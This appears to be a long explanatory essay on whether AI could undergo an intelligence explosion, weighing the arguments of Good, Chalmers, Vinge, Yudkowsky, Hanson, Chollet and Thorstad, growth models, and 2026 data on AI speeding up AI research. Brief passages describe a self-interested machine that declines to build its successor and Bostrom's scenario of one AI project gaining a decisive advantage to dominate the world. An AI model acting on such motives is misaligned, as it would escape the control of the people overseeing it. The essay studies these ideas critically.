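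The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for perhaps a hundred generations. Chalmers finds this plausible because small differences in design ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. He suggests that Turing could design a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because the thesis is about designing machines more intelligent than their designers, and Turing's machine was very useful but not more intelligent than he was.

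A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, parodied Good's argument by imagining a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though few people would expect one. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains would eventually limit progress. Machines that design machines differ from teachers because they can enlarge the brain itself. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish that an explosion would happen.

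It's also unclear what "proportionate" means without a unit of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and says that the scale must roughly match people's intuitions. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument, though he notes that it has had many defenders. According to a summary of his case, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks. But Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a stronger chess program would be at designing chess programs, which is what the thesis concerns.

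Chalmers also restated the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only an ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and another ability H that people care about and that increases with G. For example, G might be programming and H might be scientific reasoning. In *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about a discussion of Chalmers's argument, the philosopher Ned Block raises the possibility that human intelligence is a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not undergo an intelligence explosion. If so, a machine could keep improving at programming without improving at anything else.

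Chalmers's argument has an answer to this, because G only has to bring the ability to build other systems that have H. The engineers who made AlphaGo could not have beaten Ke Jie at Go themselves, but they built a program that did.

### McDermott's objections

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers. By his count, about seven rejected the singularity outright, but only three of those examined his argument in detail. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, wrote one of the three.

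According to Chalmers, McDermott first objected that each gain might be exponentially smaller than the last, so that the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every gain is at least δ. He is right that the logic is sound, but the objection still applies to one of his premises, the proportionality thesis. If gains shrink in this way, some machine will eventually be unable to create a successor that is better by δ, and the thesis is false. Chalmers accepted that this premise was open to question.

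McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods after that. In an informally stated theorem, McDermott (2012) claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense "unless P = NP". Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently even when they are very large, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have easily checked solutions but no efficient general method for finding them.

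That would limit people as well as every machine. A machine can vastly outperform humans without solving the hardest problems efficiently. For example, mathematicians have proved that no efficient method can play perfect chess on ever larger boards, yet programs beat every human on the ordinary board. McDermott's theorem therefore counts against endless growth, but not against growth far beyond the human level.

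Chalmers had a fallback argument in case machines were close to the limits of clever design. He thought a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. But he admitted he had no conclusive argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

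### Able but unwilling

Chalmers separated obstacles to what machines can do from obstacles to what people or machines will choose to do. The first kind includes diminishing returns and the possibility that people are not intelligent enough to create anything more intelligent than themselves. The second kind includes a law against advanced AI and a machine that declines to build its successor. People might design a machine not to want successors, or the machine might conclude that creating one was not in its interests. Good had imagined this last case with his selfish machine.

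Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. One machine that strongly valued creating better machines might be enough to overcome this, but only if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to restrain it.

Human restraint would have to hold despite competition between countries. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Vinge had similarly argued that automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is a strong reason to expect unilateral bans to fail, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an agreement that binds all the main competitors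 and lets them check on each other.

Even if all of Chalmers's premises are true, superintelligence is not inevitable. They imply only that it would arrive "absent defeaters", and people who accept this can still try to prevent it.

### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Good wrote confidently about what his machine would do for medicine, science and the economy. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also treated its arrival as a limit on what people could predict. He called it a point at which "our models must be discarded" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, while natural selection can test them only on living creatures. He thought machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would leave people as far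 behind as people have left other animals.

Vinge said that science-fiction writers had been among the first to notice the problem. They could once set their more extravagant inventions millions of years in the future, but now their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" in the near future.

Some things would still be predictable in an intelligence explosion. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. Even Vinge made some predictions about the world after the singularity, such as that machines of merely human intelligence would still be useful. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the point on a mailing list, with Vinge taking part. Hal Finney began with an analogy he called attractive, that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect, which suggests that trying to understand posthumans is hopeless. But insects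 make no predictions about humans at all, whereas people can at least reason about what any intelligent being would need.

Vinge also added routes to superhuman intelligence that did not require a machine to think for itself. Besides AI, he listed large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He called the gradual strengthening of human minds by computers *intelligence amplification* and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments.

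These routes make superhuman intelligence more likely overall, since only one has to succeed, but they are less likely to cause an explosion. Chalmers argued that an enhanced brain would still have a biological core, with limits on its speed and perhaps its design, so he expected enhancement to be at best a first stage.

Vinge also warned against putting too much weight on speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". His example means that speed helps a machine most with work it could eventually have done anyway. It does not refute Chalmers's Manhattan Project in a second, because the minds in that case can already do physics.

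Unlike most people who predicted the singularity, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong: growth in hardware performance would begin to level off around the early 2000s, because chip design would have become too complex to automate. The speed of individual processors did stall in the middle of that decade, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot, and total computing power kept growing.

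### One project or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, did more than anyone to spread the idea that the explosion would be sudden. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are machines running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so in theory the speed becomes infinite within that time. The laws of physics would stop the process at some point, and Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate.

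In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. By then he based his case on self-improvement rather than hardware. He pointed out that humans had improved their tools and methods for thousands of years with essentially the same brain. A program that could rewrite itself would also improve its own ability to make improvements, and he expected it to go from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He thought this would probably happen within a single project, before anyone else could catch up.

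Hanson thought that most progress comes from many small improvements, made in different places, which people then sell or copy. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would have to outdo the rest of the world combined, while one that traded with others would share its gains. He thought change could be fast, and that a future economy might double in weeks, but he denied that one small team would suddenly leave everyone else behind.

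Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) describes a game of chess that Kasparov played against thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky concluded that human brains often don't combine very efficiently. This is true when everybody has to agree on one move, but in an economy people can do different jobs.

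The second example is AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's program that learned Go without any human games. After it had played against itself for three days, this single project had surpassed everything that people had learned about the game, where Hanson's argument would have suggested a long accumulation of small lessons. But a machine used to improve batteries or medicines could not get its evidence by playing against itself.

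Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained why the dispute mattered. He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether the first project gets one depends largely on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between competitors. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a two-week takeoff before the rival started, but the two would overlap for most of a ten-year takeoff.

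A lead in time may still not be decisive. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it neither conquered the world nor prevented the Soviet bomb. Bostrom replied that a superintelligence might have a much larger advantage and fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that hold human governments back. The idea that one project could gain a decisive advantage goes beyond Good's argument, because an explosion could take place in several projects at once and give none of them such an advantage.

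### Chollet: civilisation already improves itself

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued against the idea that a machine could become ever more intelligent by tuning its own brain. He claimed that all intelligence is specialised, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than random chance across all possible problems. On this argument, intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular problem, and nothing could be more intelligent in general.

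MIRI's reply accepts the theorem and denies that it matters, because the real world is not a random sample of all possible worlds. Yudkowsky illustrates this with rules for predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works perfectly for one coin and badly for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

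(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67 per cent. The rule soon does nearly as well as the fixed one on the first coin, and far better on coins with a different bias. A human can also notice that a coin always repeats the sequence heads, tails, tails, a pattern Laplace's rule cannot capture. Each of these predictors succeeds in more environments than the one before, so we can fairly call it more general, although none of them would help in a world without patterns.

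Chollet also argued that if the brain were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all very similar, so differences between people are little guide to what a very different brain could do. The cleverest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but that does not show that humans would never reach the Moon. This reply works against the claim that intelligence brings little power, but it does not answer Chollet's point that every mind needs experience of its surroundings. A machine might, however, get that experience in three days instead of thirty years.

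A better objection is that civilisation as a whole already improves itself, using science and computers to make better science and computers, yet no explosion has followed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between the intelligence of an individual and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using technology and other means. In Chollet's view, whenever one part of a self-improving system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, so science has made roughly linear progress despite its new tools. His argument challenges the premises that gains stay proportionate and that nothing else runs short. Even so, The Decoder reports that his later laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science.

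Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially rather than linearly, so people must have found ways around its bottlenecks. He is right about the economy, but at 3 per cent a year it takes over 23 years to double, which is too slow to resemble an explosion. His better argument was about the speed of the feedback loop. Neutrons in a nuclear weapon release more neutrons, just as wealth produces more wealth, but vastly faster. Civilisation's loop runs through human brains, which think slowly and have to learn everything again in each generation. A loop that ran through machines would not have that delay.

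Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hinder a single machine. If progress is linear instead because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, machines will face the same problem.

The two men therefore disagree mainly about how much bottlenecks would slow progress. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who still had to wait for their computers to finish experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up 50 times instead of 1,000. Bottlenecks would then remove 95 per cent of the benefit, but the researchers would still do 50 years of work in a year.

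## When feedback speeds growth up and when it dies out

Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed that science and technology help to produce more science and technology, yet they disagreed about where this leads. Feedback alone does not decide the matter. It can produce growth that slows down, growth that keeps a constant pace or growth that runs away, and one equation covers all three:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here I stands for the machines' intelligence, dI/dt for how fast it rises, and c for the general pace of improvement. The exponent k measures how strongly intelligence contributes to its own growth. If k is 0, there is no feedback, and I rises by the same amount every year. If k is above 0, machines improve faster as they become more intelligent. Good's argument gives a reason to think k is above 0, but an explosion requires it to be above 1.

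Suppose that I starts at 1 and that c is 0.5 a year:

| k | I after three years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | 16 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

When k is 0.5, the machines keep improving themselves for ever, but each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. When k is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Chalmers's proportionality thesis leads to this case if every generation of machines takes equally long to build. When k is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that I reaches 100 after 3.6 years, 1,600 after 3.9 and infinity after four. Any k above 1 eventually makes I infinite, but at 1.01 this would take 200 years.

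The equation can predict infinite values because it treats c and k as constants, but the supply of chips and electricity is limited, and no program can be more efficient than the best possible one. As machines approach such limits, k falls and the curve flattens. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives the example of a 1960 model of world population. It assumed hyperbolic growth, the kind that a k above 1 produces, and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

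Growth can't really become infinite, but that doesn't determine how much growth would happen before it stopped. In the example with k at 1.5, a limit that stopped growth once the machines had improved a hundredfold would take effect less than five months before the formula reaches infinity.

### From k to r

Nobody can measure k directly, because intelligence has no unit. Software efficiency is easier to measure, since it doubles when the same result needs half as much computing power. So researchers usually try to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

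Suppose that AI systems have taken over all research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. What happens next depends on how much more research the next doubling needs:

- If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes only 71 per cent as long.
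- If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research, and twice as many researchers do it in the same time.
- If r is ⅔, each doubling needs 2.8 times as much research, so it takes 41 per cent longer even with twice as many researchers.

These are the same three kinds of growth as in the table, because under these assumptions k = 2 − 1/r. Software progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

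Discoveries get harder in all three cases. Even when r is 2, the twentieth doubling takes over 700 times as much research as the first, but by then there are more than 500,000 times as many researchers. Self-improvement would die out only if the difficulty grew faster than the number of researchers, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to show that it would.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

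Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on machines that infer general rules from examples, wrote the feedback down as equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), twenty years after Good's paper. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace of this fall was proportional to the number of computer scientists. If AI systems doubled that number, the cost would halve every two years.

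Let N be the size of the community, human and artificial together, with the human one counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, compared with the start, and M the yearly spending on AI scientists. Then:

dN/dt = M × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × N

The first equation says that money buys more AI scientists when computing is cheap, and the second that more scientists make computing cheaper faster. The number 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4, which gives one halving of cost every four years when N is 1. Together, the two equations give:

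dN/dt = 0.087 × (N² − 1) + M

Once N is large, the N² term dominates, so the model behaves like the growth equation with k = 2, and N becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive level of spending. Solomonoff estimated that this would take 4.6 years if one year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. It would take 11.1 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because feedback produces most of the growth.

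Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 but only $100 million forty years later. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them, the "infinity point" would arrive about 11 years later. He assumed that programmers would meanwhile have worked out how to make such a machine think.

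Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he did not take this one literally. He still expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he admitted that he had only faith that more would be discovered. His equations also assume that each halving of the cost takes the same amount of research, however many halvings came before, which is even more doubtful.

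### Reinvestment and recalcitrance

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the key issue was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra mental work a mind gains by working to build bigger, faster or better minds. He looked for evidence in human evolution, Moore's law (the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years) and the progress of chess programs. He argued that evolution did not need ever longer periods to get from apes to people, so improvements near the human level can't have been getting much harder to find. But this evidence comes from a single line of descent, which people study because it succeeded.

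Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expressed the same idea as a ratio. A system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the *optimisation power* applied to it (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its *recalcitrance* (how hard it is to improve). Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, k is 1. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence quadruples, k is 0.5, and if it halves every time intelligence doubles, k is 2.

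According to Thorstad, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months if people and the machine contribute equally at the start and recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence. The model is internally consistent, but it relies on falling recalcitrance, and economists have found the opposite in most fields of research.

### Ideas get harder to find

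The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. As Thorstad reports, they found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry put far more money and labour into research. Other fields show a similar pattern. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

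These findings contradict Solomonoff's assumption that each halving of cost takes the same amount of research, but they do not show that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold to keep this up, it doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5, provided that the industry's total research grew in step with its yearly research. If better chips could do all the work of designing and making their successors, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. But chips also need factories, which take years to build.

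Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is that ideas get harder to find. Another is that the growth it requires is so implausible from the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even with a doubling every two years it would need 20. An explosion has to be faster than that and continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice.

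The starting odds need not be so low. Ordinary economic models can produce hyperbolic growth, even when ideas get harder to find, if machines can replace researchers and the extra output pays for more machines. A critic then has to say which of these assumptions is false. But Thorstad is right that rapid growth would also have to last, and a few years of fast progress would be little evidence that it will continue long enough to produce a thousandfold increase.

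According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, even a small decline in research productivity has substantial effects as it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. But the number of AI researchers also compounds. If each doubling of efficiency needs 10 per cent more research than the last, then after 20 doublings the next one needs nearly seven times as much research as the first. By then, the same chips can run about a million times as many AI researchers. Progress would slow only if productivity fell by more than half with each doubling.

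Thorstad shares Chollet's worry about bottlenecks, which is harder to dismiss. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* mentions search, computation, storage and many smaller components that AI progress relies on. But a bottleneck usually limits growth without preventing it. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can still be done up to ten times as fast.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the rest think it already has. Its end would stop Solomonoff's loop, which depends on ever cheaper hardware, but not a loop in which better software runs on existing chips. Software also has a limit, but nobody knows how far away it is.

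Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential increases in computing power have produced linear gains. If intelligence had kept pace with Moore's law for fifty years, machines would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, and he reasonably asks what "intelligence" could mean in that claim. The estimates of r avoid this problem because they measure how much research the software can do, not how intelligent it is.

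### Estimates of r

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. They relied on historical evidence of how software has responded to research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite the report as evidence that software progress does not accelerate while people do the research. The two claims are compatible because automation adds a feedback loop in which better software supplies more researchers.

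If r is above 1, progress would accelerate, but r alone does not determine how far it would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore add three other quantities: how much automation speeds up research at the start, how far software is from its effective limits, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. For example, if 1,000 copies of a program all try the same idea, the work of 999 is redundant.

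Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing steadily. They assume that each has tripled every year, so r is exactly 1, on the border between acceleration and slowdown. But they also list other published estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and those give very different results:

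| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. If effort has grown more than threefold a year, every value of r in the table is too high.

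These estimates also assume that research alone produced the gains in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so some of the gains may depend on ever more computing power. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough chips to exploit it, and research on fixed hardware would soon stall. Alternatively, the economists suggest that companies may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs, and that they might have found other methods with a fixed supply of chips.

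### Can researchers replace chips?

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a similar problem for technology in general. It gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research, and physical labour and equipment 30 per cent, because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. With these weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, if physical labour and equipment stay the same. If the same weights applied to AI software, r would have to exceed about 1.4, rather than 1, for growth to speed up. If experiments counted for half, r would have to exceed 2.

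This model assumes that extra thinking always helps, though less and less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test this assumption by estimating the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each proportional improvement to be easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers was enough to cause an explosion.

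Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest computing can easily substitute for researchers. With this approach, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

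Their second approach counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As models get larger, an experiment close to the size of the newest model needs more computing, so its price can rise even while computing gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So, from the same data, the bottleneck seems either avoidable or almost absolute, depending on whether research needs raw computing power or experiments close to the size of the newest model.

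The weakest assumption concerns the amount of computing used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. In the second approach, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs, though the two figures may not measure the same things. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

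Whitfill and Wu also suggest that researchers could get around the bottleneck by running smaller tests. If they can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. People already do this to some extent, and if AI systems turned out to be much better at it, the shortage of chips during an intelligence explosion would be less severe.

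Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops could sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But they expect these loops to be slower, because they require building factories, data centres and power stations.

### A calculation from September 2026

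Unlike most earlier modellers, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much better AI has to make research before progress sustains itself. Two of the economists work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. In a METR research note (2026), they say they wanted to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate.

They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. It occurs if a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency increases the absolute rate at which efficiency improves by more than 1 per cent. This is equivalent to k being above 1, but k can change as the software improves.

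To apply the condition, they multiply three numbers, which must come to more than 1:

r × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability)

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. From Epoch AI's data on existing models, they estimate the last number at 6.5, meaning that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. When r is 1, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same pace, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent, continuously compounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

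Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point actually contributes. They make a rough estimate from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made Anthropic's research four times as productive over that range, as its own engineers' estimates would suggest, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun.

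The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, as the highest estimate of software progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the assumed 9 per cent would exceed it. If r were 0.8, the threshold would rise to over 18 per cent. The highest value of r is also the least certain, because research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

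An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10 per cent and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have raised it by more than 16 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

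If an intelligence explosion began, it might be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing software run faster, and less with inventing new designs for models. AI might also improve quickly at mathematics and at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work.

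A test with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, shows how early gains can run out. METR estimated that each 1 per cent increase in training speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents made their first improvements for much less money, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. The comparison with people is based on a single run by the agents, so it is weak evidence of how far later models will get.

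*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of AI progress separately. Greater efficiency means that the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, greater efficiency alone can never make research more than ten times as fast. If greater capability reduces their share to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. The model does not cover shortages of chips, which might delay experiments even if AI could do every research task.

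## How far AI now speeds up AI research

The models of feedback describe what would happen once machines did all, or nearly all, of the research on AI. At present they do part of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how large that part is. The figures cover very different kinds of work, which fall into four stages:

1. AI writes code that a researcher asks for and checks.
2. AI carries out set tasks. A person chooses the goal, and the AI finds a way to reach it.
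3. AI runs whole projects. It chooses the experiments, judges the results and decides when to abandon an approach.
4. AI builds its successor without people.

Good's argument was about machines that build their successors. Building a successor is much harder than writing code, partly because of Minsky's condition that a program must be able to recognise an improvement when it finds one.

### Writing the code

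By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines that went into production and can be traced to Claude. This method is conservative because the records have gaps and other automatic tools, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

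How much code AI writes is a poor guide to how much time it saves. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

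One of Anthropic's own examples shows why the speedup is hard to measure. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes, though useful, were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

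In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, compared with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

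### Carrying out set tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

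The size of these gains depends on how much the original code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading them as savings in real training. The code that trains the largest models probably contains much less waste, because engineers have spent years tuning it. The test is better evidence of how quickly the models have improved at one kind of work, where someone else sets the goal and a timer immediately shows whether a change has helped.

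OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of tasks. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal, based on its own measurements.

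OpenAI's AI intern still needs considerable supervision. Over six months, even when it succeeded at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of them. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the results and left out uncertain outcomes. Anthropic, which used a separate copy of Claude to judge the results, reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' success rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction.

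OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The figure adds up how long agents ran, in units of eight hours, whether or not their work succeeded. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

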